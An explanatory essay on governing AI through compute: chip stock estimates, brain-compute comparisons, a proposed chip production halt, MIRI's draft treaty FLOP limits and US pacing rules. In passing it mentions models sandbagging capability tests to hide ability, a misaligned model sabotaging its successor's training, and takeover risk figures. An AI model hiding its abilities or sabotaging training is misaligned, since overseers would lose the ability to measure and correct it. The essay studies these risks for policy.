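# Governing AI when existing chips are enough for superintelligence

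## What it means for existing chips to be enough, and how many there are

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling the hardware it runs on. Companies build the most capable AI systems with very large numbers of specialized chips, which are expensive, hard to make, and easier to count than software or ideas. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Many proposals for slowing or pausing AI would go further and cap or stop production of these chips worldwide.

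Controls like these act mainly on chips that nobody has made or delivered yet. They would achieve much less if the chips already in data centers were enough to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has established that they are enough, and informed people's estimates of how many it would take differ by many orders of magnitude. If existing chips are enough, governments will need other tools, and which ones could work depends heavily on whether "enough" means every AI chip on Earth, one server room, or something in between.

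### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built to do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference chip. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are also AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the H100's release price as $34,000 in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The overview puts the power draw of a typical AI chip at around 1,000 watts, about as much as a running microwave oven.

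A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second, which is higher when the arithmetic is less precise. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits per value doubles the speed. The H100 is rated at a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about half that with 16-bit numbers.

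A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so they can work on one job. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiles data on more than 500 clusters. The largest had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware, and drew about as much power as a medium-sized city.

Developers use clusters to make models. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that creates or changes those weights. It usually starts with predicting enormous amounts of text and includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. The same chips can generally do both, so a data center used to run a chatbot today could be used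 to train a new model next week.

The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which is the number of chips times their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. A developer with fewer chips can therefore reach the same total by running them longer. Algorithmic progress also lowers the computation needed to reach a given capability, on old chips as well as new ones. For instance, FlashAttention reorganizes a common set of operations so that existing chips finish them faster, and mixture-of-experts designs save computation by using only part of a model's weights for each piece of text.

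### The installed stock

Chips differ a lot in computing power, so a simple count of them is not very informative. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* instead reports H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at this precision, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

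Epoch AI released its chip sales database on January 8, 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch's announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice New York City's average power consumption, and a data center needs roughly as much again for servers, networking and cooling.

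By May the estimate had gone up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Not all of those were running, because chips take weeks or months to install. With a lag of one quarter between sale and use, about 16 million were in operation at the turn of the year; with a lag of two quarters, about 12 million. (Epoch AI also counts roughly 20 million physical chips shipped by late 2025. The match looks like a coincidence: weaker old chips and stronger new ones happen to average out near one H100 each.)

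The stock tripled in 2025, by the same estimate. Epoch AI finds that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after ChatGPT set off the boom, the rate was nearer sixfold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, a tenth of all the capacity sold up to the end of 2025. If the 2.6-fold growth applies to the cumulative stock, the roughly 16 million sold by the third quarter of 2025 would have grown to about 40 million a year later. This is an extrapolation, not an Epoch AI count, so the calculations below use 15 million, which is now a conservative lower bound.

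All of these totals are approximate. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips and quarters have a 90% interval that spans about a factor of two. The total leaves out smaller chip designers and unsold inventory, and it still counts chips that have failed or gone out of service, though correcting for those would probably change little because most of the stock is under two years old. H100-equivalents are also based on chips' specified arithmetic speed, but memory and the links between chips affect performance too. On Epoch AI's measure of how well hardware runs AI agents, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year when plain 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so newer chips are better at some kinds of work than their H100-equivalents suggest. None of this changes the total by a factor of ten, and the disputes about whether the stock is enough involve factors much larger than ten.

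Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the most, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page summarizes a separate analysis of customs records, which tracks where chips ended up rather than who bought them. It found that about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

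The companies that build the most capable models mostly do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five leading laboratories at the end of 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
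|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. So well over half of the world's AI computing power was being used for something other than frontier AI development, such as ranking posts and advertisements, serving open-weight models, or running systems for biology or robotics. A government that wants to know which chips could be used to build superintelligence would need to count these as well as the laboratories' own.

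### What the stock could compute

Take a large training run by the standards of the mid-2020s: 100,000 H100s for 120 days. Assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, meaning that the chips reach 40% of their peak speed on average because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Then:

100,000 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 10.4 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is close to the largest training estimate that Epoch AI has published for any model. Epoch has little data on closed models from after early 2025, so the true record may well be higher. In what follows, "a reference run" means this amount of computation. Training in 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would double this amount.

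A reference run uses 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the stock of 15 million could in principle carry out about 150 runs at once. OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was enough for 17 runs, and the 5% that Chinese companies owned was enough for about 10. A single job using all 15 million for the same 120 days would total about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The chips in the pooled figure would be hard to use together. They belong to many owners, come in incompatible designs and sit in hundreds of buildings with comparatively slow links between them, and most are busy with paying customers. But some individual sites are large enough to do a reference run on their own. Meta's Prometheus data center had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, according to Epoch AI's tracking of the largest sites, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million that summer. Prometheus could finish a reference run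 in about 16 days, and Colossus 2, at its planned size, in about 11. About two dozen sites in the same data had passed 100,000 H100-equivalents by early June 2026, including Alibaba's at Zhangbei in China.

### The case for halting chip production

In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the AI safety researcher David Krueger argued for controlling the supply of chips. He said people used to think nobody could regulate AI because anyone could build it on a laptop in a garage, but current systems take hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and highly specialized equipment. He mentioned ways to govern that equipment in use, such as listing the AI systems that owners may run on it, or tracking its location in case governments have to recall it. But he thought technical verification would be more complicated and less robust than stopping production, and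 he wanted to stop both the building and the maintenance of chip factories. His aim was to gain time, because he thought there were perhaps a few years left and no time to look for the perfect solution.

The structure of the industry supports him on robustness. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines those factories need, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain. Inspectors would have to watch a few very conspicuous suppliers. They could let phone and laptop chips through,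 since these differ noticeably from AI chips.

Inspectors need continuous physical access to data centers to know what existing chips are doing, because an owner can switch a cluster from permitted to forbidden work without moving anything. A mistake at a data center could mean missing the training run itself, whereas a mistake at a chip factory lets out some extra chips, which take months to become a working cluster. So Krueger's ranking seems right about which rule is easier to enforce, but that doesn't show that the easier rule would still be enough.

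Stopping production also has a drawback for verification. According to the same essay, inspectors could check chips remotely if manufacturers designed new ones for that purpose. A complete halt would rule out those new chips and leave only hardware that wasn't designed to be monitored.

### What a halt achieves, depending on how much is enough

The claim that existing chips are enough can mean that all installed chips together would suffice, that one large existing cluster would, or that a few dozen chips would. The value of halting chip production differs in each case.

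Suppose superintelligence takes about as much computation as the whole existing stock of chips, 15 million H100-equivalents, can do in 120 days. A halt to chip production would then be very valuable, because no company has that much hardware and only the United States government could realistically commandeer most of it. The halt would also prevent further growth in the stock, which has been roughly tripling every year and would be about nine times as large after two more years of production. Epoch AI projects that a single site, Meta's Hyperion, will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. If production halts before those chips exist, no single site will come near the requirement.

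A production halt cannot stop existing chips from eventually reaching the requirement if it is a fixed total of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because FLOP accumulate. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents would reach that total in about a year, OpenAI's 1.7 million in a little under three years, and a single site of 1.1 million in four and a half. These times assume current methods, and any improvement in algorithms would shorten them. Under this version, a halt gives a few years in which no small group can reach the total quietly, which is roughly the breathing room that Krueger asked for. The halt has to come early, though, because it limits the stock only to the chips already delivered when it starts.

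Suppose instead that a reference run on **one large cluster** would be enough, given methods that someone has or will soon find. Around two dozen sites are already big enough. A halt would still help somewhat by limiting how many parties have such a cluster and by preventing their owners from running ten attempts where they can now run one. But every current owner could still go ahead.

Waiting for existing chips to wear out could take decades. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it, but chips drop out of frontier training because better ones replace them. Without new chips, owners would keep old hardware running for as long as it worked, and how long that would be is disputed. If, for illustration, half of all chips failed every four years, the stock would shrink from 150 clusters of reference size to one in about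 29 years. A developer willing to let a training run take a year instead of four months could also use a third as many chips. Algorithms would likely keep improving over those decades unless a separate rule prevented it.

**If a few dozen chips are enough**, the halt achieves essentially nothing within any period that matters. The stock contains more than 400,000 groups of three dozen H100-equivalents. At the same assumed failure rate, it would take about 75 years for failures to leave only one group. A few dozen chips fit in a handful of servers and need about as much electricity as a few dozen homes, so they also lack most of the features that make large data centers easy to find.

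The few-dozen-chip version assumes much more progress than the one-cluster version. Three dozen H100s would take about 900 years to complete a 2025-sized reference run. Methods would have to improve by a factor of roughly a thousand for those chips to match that run within a year, and by more if superintelligence requires more than the run delivers.

The usefulness of Krueger's proposal therefore depends on how many existing chips are enough for superintelligence. The proposal keeps most of its force if the whole stock is needed, only supplements other measures if one cluster is enough, and is close to irrelevant if a few dozen chips are enough. His remark about tracking chips in case of a recall suggests that he does not regard the installed ones as harmless. *If Anyone Builds It* explicitly bases its plan on the assumption that training a leading model will continue to take more than 100,000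 chips, a level at which governments could detect every relevant site. It warns that continued research would make smaller and smaller numbers of chips dangerous.

### Why the existing chips might be enough

The most direct argument compares chips with brains. Human intelligence runs on about three pounds of tissue, so the brain's computation gives some idea of how much is enough, at least with the right software. Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts the signals that reach the brain's synapses. There are perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving roughly 0.1 to 1 signal per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Another method scales up from artificial systems that do the work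 of a small piece of neural tissue, such as the retina, and another derives an upper limit from the brain's energy budget. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed.

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16 bits. On Carlsmith's central estimate, that is roughly the raw computing power of one human brain, so the installed stock of chips has the computing power of roughly 15 million brains. If a brain's computing power is 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the stock would match 150,000 brains, and if it is 10²¹, the very top of his range, the stock would match about 15.

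That comparison is for running a mind. The natural comparison for training one is the computation a brain performs while it learns. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty. This is one four-hundredth of a reference run, and three dozen H100s at 40% utilization could do it in a little over two years. Such reasoning is why the few-dozen version deserves to be taken seriously. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, has argued along these lines that a human-level system with the right learning algorithm might need no more than a gaming graphics card to run.

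Developers have already used hundreds of times a human lifetime's computation to train single models, without producing superintelligence. Either the brain does much more computation than Carlsmith's central figure, current training methods are far less efficient than whatever the brain does, or the brain starts life with a great deal already in place (discussed below). The second possibility is the uncomfortable one for policy, because it would mean that very large efficiency gains are possible and nobody has found them yet. Such a gain might come from a new idea, without any new hardware to serve as a warning.

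Another argument is that training keeps getting cheaper, through both better chips and better methods. Computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, but that gain comes from better chips and would end if chip production halted. Only better methods would let a fixed stock of chips do more. One of the easier improvements, lower numerical precision, is mostly used up. Epoch AI notes that common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go lower. The other improvements show no comparable limit, and their pace determines how soon one cluster would be enough, rather than the whole stock.

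AI systems increasingly take part in AI research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If these systems speed up the search for better methods, a fixed stock of chips would become more capable at an increasing rate. *If Anyone Builds It* says control could become especially difficult at that point, because the systems are easy to copy and take far less hardware to run than to train.

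### Why they might not be

The brain comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain, so that a newborn does not start from random weights. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons that all nervous systems over that history performed around 10⁴¹ FLOP. The installed stock of chips, at 40% utilization, performs about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year, so it would need about 500 billion years to match that total. Hardly anybody thinks that engineers have to repeat evolution's blind search, and language models take a shortcut by learning from text that humans have already written. Still, a lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP and evolution's 10⁴¹ are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, and the brain comparison alone does not establish where in that range the real requirement falls.

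A second doubt concerns returns to scale. Much of the progress since 2010 has come from using more computation, with the amount behind notable models growing 4.1-fold per year in the data of Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, 150 times a reference run is about three and a half years of growth, so anyone who thinks superintelligence is three years of such growth away should accept the whole-stock version. If it is ten years away, with no large savings from better methods, reaching it would take more than a million times the computation, and a production halt would still be the decisive measure.

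Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis partly supports the view that growth in computation matters. Epoch calls the scaling of computation the key physical trend behind frontier progress, and doubts that the trend can last much longer without a transformation of the economy. But it sees no reason to expect progress to stop if growth slows, because companies can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of computation. Epoch was writing for another purpose, but companies would be in the same situation if chip production halted, so its analysis does not support the view that a halt would freeze capabilities.

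The last doubt is that development takes computation for experiments as well as for the reference run at the end. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If researchers can only test new methods in large trials, a fixed stock of chips also limits how fast they can find the savings that would make the stock sufficient. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, has argued similarly for long timelines, on the grounds that research effort and computation complement each other, so adding more of one without the other brings diminishing returns.

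Whoever finds a thousandfold saving in compute will most likely have used far more than a few dozen chips to find it, which is probably the strongest reason to doubt the few-dozen version. It counts less against the one-cluster version. A laboratory with 1.7 million H100-equivalents can run many large experiments before it commits to anything, and OpenAI used about half of its chips for research and development in 2025. Also, only the first party has to run the experiments needed to discover the method. Once the method is public or stolen, the next user needs only enough chips for the final run, and those chips may already be installed.

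## Limiting training runs instead of chip supply

Governments can also leave installed chips in place and regulate what owners compute with them. The simplest such rule is a training limit, a legal cap on the total FLOP used to train a model. A company could own a million chips and use all of them to sell chatbot answers, and it would break the law only if it trained a model above the limit. The limit can stay the same if the number of chips triples, although more chips make it harder to enforce.

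Several laws already use training FLOP to decide which developers have extra duties, but a developer who meets those duties can train as large a model as it likes. Toby Ord (2025) lists the main laws in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. The European Union's AI Act puts additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, made companies report models above 10²⁶. California's law combines a computation threshold with a revenue threshold.

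Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide ceiling on training runs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as do Yudkowsky and Soares.

### The draft agreement

The treaty would start with the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues expect them to bring in nearly everyone else. The two governments would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate inspections, keep registers of chips and propose changes to the numerical limits. Its director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

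The training limits are only one part of the proposed treaty, and MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes all fifteen articles. Governments would also have to gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored sites, let inspectors check what those clusters compute, and stop research that leads toward superintelligence. Chip factories could keep running as long as the coalition could track their output, which makes the plan more permissive than Krueger's. If someone tried to build superintelligence anyway, the treaty would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities. Countries would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving.

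The limits themselves are short enough to fit in a table.

| Size of the run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors must approve and may monitor |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is any training after the initial stage, called pre-training. The draft also treats all further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

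A developer planning a run in the middle band must tell the Technical Body before starting. The developer hands over all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and gives staff supervised access to the data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, then approve the run in writing. The Technical Body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

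Developers have to count operations either in the number format they used or converted to 16-bit, whichever total is higher. Operations in 8-bit numbers therefore count in full, even though they take less computation than 16-bit ones.

As worded, though, the limits apply to each run separately, even when successive runs train the same model. A company could give an existing model a hundred training runs of just under 10²² FLOP each without having to report any of them. Together, the runs would use nearly ten times the post-training limit. Counting all the training a model has ever received would close this gap, but it would require a training history for every model, including those that anyone can download.

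### Where the numbers come from

Scher and colleagues would limit the computation used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and after training a dangerous model would already exist. They describe their specific numbers as best guesses.

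The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is slightly below the compute used to train strong models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues expect models trained below the ceiling with mid-2025 algorithms to be safe, and they want some margin because algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect. They compare the ceiling to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits low enough that the great powers had to scrap warships they already had.

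This ceiling is less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about one four-hundredth of a reference run. But it happens to equal the computation a human brain performs over thirty years, on Carlsmith's central estimate. If that estimate is right and somebody discovered a learning method as efficient as the brain's, a legal run might produce a human-level system. The ceiling is therefore reassuring only while training methods stay roughly as inefficient as they are now, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

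**The 10²³ limit on post-training** exists because many large models have already been released. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Many have open weights, so a treaty couldn't stop people from running them, but it could stop people from improving them a lot. DeepSeek, for example, built its reasoning model R1, which works through problems at length before answering, by training V3 further. The paper puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Based on rounded totals for the two models, the extra training took roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, around ten times what the draft would allow. The paper doesn't explain why the limit is a tenth of the main ceiling rather than some other fraction.

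The 10²² threshold for monitoring is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach it, so nobody would cross it by accident with a home computer. Models of this size have seemed harmless so far. Monitoring the band above the threshold would also show the Technical Body how much a given amount of computation can achieve. The Technical Body could tighten the limits if models in that band started getting noticeably better.

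### How quickly existing clusters reach the limits

Under the reference run's assumptions (16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization), a cluster of 100,000 H100s passes 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Smaller clusters take proportionally longer.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 293 days |
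| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days | 80 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |

Inspectors who visited the largest cluster once a month could miss an entire run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling. Meta's Prometheus site, with roughly 760,000 H100-equivalents, could pass the ceiling in less than an hour. An illegal run also leaves much less evidence than an illegal missile. Its product is a file of weights that someone can copy elsewhere, and the chips could be back to serving customers by the next inspection.

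The draft requires approval before a run starts and gives inspectors ongoing physical access. At large sites there's very little time to catch a run partway through, so the limit works mostly as a ban on starting certain runs.

A cheater also wouldn't need the whole cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 1,000 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month while the other 99% did permitted work. To enforce the ceiling, inspectors would have to detect a 1% diversion, which is much harder than noticing that a whole data center has switched from serving a chatbot to training a new model.

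Very small clusters are so slow that the limit needs almost no enforcement, which is why Scher and colleagues set 16 H100s as the largest cluster that can go unmonitored. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which implies faster training than the assumptions in the table. At that speed, 16 chips take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ceiling.

### Reinforcement learning and inference scaling

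A FLOP limit is useful only to the extent that capability rises with training computation, and for several years it did so fairly predictably. By late 2024, though, much larger pre-training runs were reportedly producing only modest gains. Ord suggests that developers may be running out of good training data.

Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's results on a hard mathematics test showed that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning after pre-training, and also with more inference computation, which lets the finished model work longer on each question. Ord calls growth in inference computation "inference scaling", and he thinks its effects on governance depend on whether developers use it during or after training.

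Compute that developers use after training doesn't count toward a training limit. Ord cites Epoch AI research finding that ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. If this held for two steps in a row, a model trained at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling and run with a hundred times the usual inference would perform like one trained with between 9 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 9 to 100 times the ceiling, and the developer would not have broken any rule. This is a crude extrapolation, and the benefit of extra inference often levels off after a few factors of ten. The benefit is also concentrated in tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and in tasks that take people a long time.

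A model that needs a hundred times as much inference can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. This helps regulators somewhat, because a company couldn't immediately put the model to work across the economy. But Ord also notes that it doesn't help much against someone who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about making a biological weapon.

Inference during training is a less clear-cut case. A developer can have a model spend a lot of computation on hard problems, keep the best solutions, and train the model to produce solutions of that quality directly. The improved model then works on harder problems, and the cycle repeats. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on data generated by o1. He thinks such cycles could become a form of recursive self-improvement and bring transformative AI sooner.

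The MIRI draft's definition of a training run covers reinforcement learning and self-play. But it isn't obvious how the draft would count the computation if a company ran an approved model for months, saved the output, and later trained on it in a fairly small run. Most of that computation would look like ordinary inference.

A FLOP count can also overstate how much post-training improves a model. Ord estimates that xAI used around 10²⁶ FLOP to post-train Grok 4, roughly as much as for pre-training, and he sees little sign that its performance improved significantly as a result. He suspects that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient at this scale, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1 became a much better reasoner than V3 with something like a hundredth of the computation. So a regulator can't infer much about a model's capabilities from the total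 FLOP of its post-training alone.

I don't think this makes training limits useless. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the shift and think their agreement would still work if governments adopted it soon. But since strong pre-trained models already exist, much of the danger lies in what developers can still add to them, so the 10²³ FLOP post-training limit is probably now more important than the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that gets most of the attention. Drafters could also count the computation used to generate training data toward a model's total. The other proposals limit something other than total FLOP.

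### Rules on how companies use their computing power

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four ways to pace AI development within the United States. The group would generally introduce the rules from easiest to hardest, but would use only one of the two middle options.

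**All computation goes to outside customers.** Companies could keep selling access to existing models but couldn't use any chips to train new ones. This amounts to a training limit of zero, so nobody would have to count FLOP. The AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap. Companies could prepare by generating large amounts of training data before the rule started, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply, so progress might jump when the rule ended.

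A minimum-share rule would require companies to use at least, say, 70% of their computation to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with wide internal access would check the shares.

A company could cheat on the customer share by having a friendly outside firm buy inference, use it to generate training data, and send the data back. It could also train on logs of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

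The safety share has a different problem, which is that safety research is often also capabilities research. The proposed solution is to make companies publish the code and results. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would then pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But if publication rules are too strict, companies won't use their real production systems in safety experiments, which will make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules seemed to work.

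Percentage limits also leave the largest companies with a lot of computation. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is about 87,000. At 40% utilization, those 87,000 would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for more than two reference runs. The allowance would also grow with every new data center. If one large cluster is enough for superintelligence, minimum shares would delay the largest companies but not stop them.

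One option is to let companies use AI systems in their research only if those systems finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule has little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one. When progress is fast, companies have to work with much weaker tools. There is some evidence that progress is speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an investigation at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a nine-month-old model is as far behind as an eighteen-month-old one used to be.

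The rule would also delay when a misaligned model becomes capable of sabotaging its successor's training. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Someone would also have to decide when training ends, as a reader commented on the AI Futures Project blog. Companies update models constantly and could keep adjusting a model after declaring it finished. The same reader worried that capabilities would build up for nine months without real-world feedback on whether the new models were aligned.

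Under a **ceiling on assessed risk**, independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set maximum. The AI Futures Project would most like to see this option done well, because it rewards companies for being safer as well as slower. For example, a company might choose a less efficient design that humans can monitor more easily.

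In its example, the AI Futures Project supposes that the final stage, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover. It thinks regulation could reduce this risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and translates that into a ceiling of roughly 1% per month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, this is close to the target, since 54 company-months at 1% each compound to a 42% risk. But the rule is meant to lengthen this stage. Over 30 months, the same ceiling would permit a total risk of about 60%, so regulators would have to lower the monthly figure as the slowdown lengthened.

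This approach depends on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of computation is harder to abuse this way because it applies equally to everyone.

### What the modelling suggests

The AI Futures Project tested these rules in its own model of AI progress. For the minimum shares, it assumed that the rule starts once AI can fully automate coding, that 5% of computation goes to capabilities research, and that spillover from safety research contributes as much as another 5% would. In the model, most of the extra time from minimum shares comes while AI is still relatively weak. Under the nine-month rule, by contrast, progress is faster at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones. The AI Futures Project considers time at the higher levels more valuable because the risks are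 greater there and the AI systems available to help with safety research are better.

These results depend on the model's assumptions about how AI research speeds itself up. Nobody has been able to test those assumptions at the relevant levels, so I'd trust the ordering more than any particular delay. The forecasts behind the modelling have also changed. In August, team members' median dates for fully automated coding ranged from 2027 to 2030, but Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group has since shortened its timelines in response to METR's findings.

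Competition from China limits how long a purely American rule could delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project estimates the US lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers rely partly on American models and algorithms. An international agreement could last for years or decades.

The group would also like to measure capabilities directly, using an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and then adjust the shares if progress were too fast. Companies might train models to do badly on the tests, but auditors could check for this by briefly training a model on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. But Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

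### Legal authority and access

The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could require pacing today with little preparation. A commenter on its blog replied that no existing law gives the government this power. The two obvious candidates are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers act doesn't authorize tariffs, and the commenter expects judges to be equally skeptical of using it to restrict training runs. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial production, but Congress wrote it to increase output, and using it to limit data centers would require a novel reading of the law. The commenter estimates that passing a new law, funding an agency and writing the rules would take four to six years.

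Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks, and that the executive branch already pressures AI companies without a specific law. Both points seem true, but informal pressure is a weak basis for a rule that costs companies billions of dollars and that they could challenge in court. Congress needs an emergency to legislate that fast, and ideally a bill that is already written. So I think the commenter is right that "today" is too optimistic for a binding rule, but probably too pessimistic about how long one would take after a serious incident.

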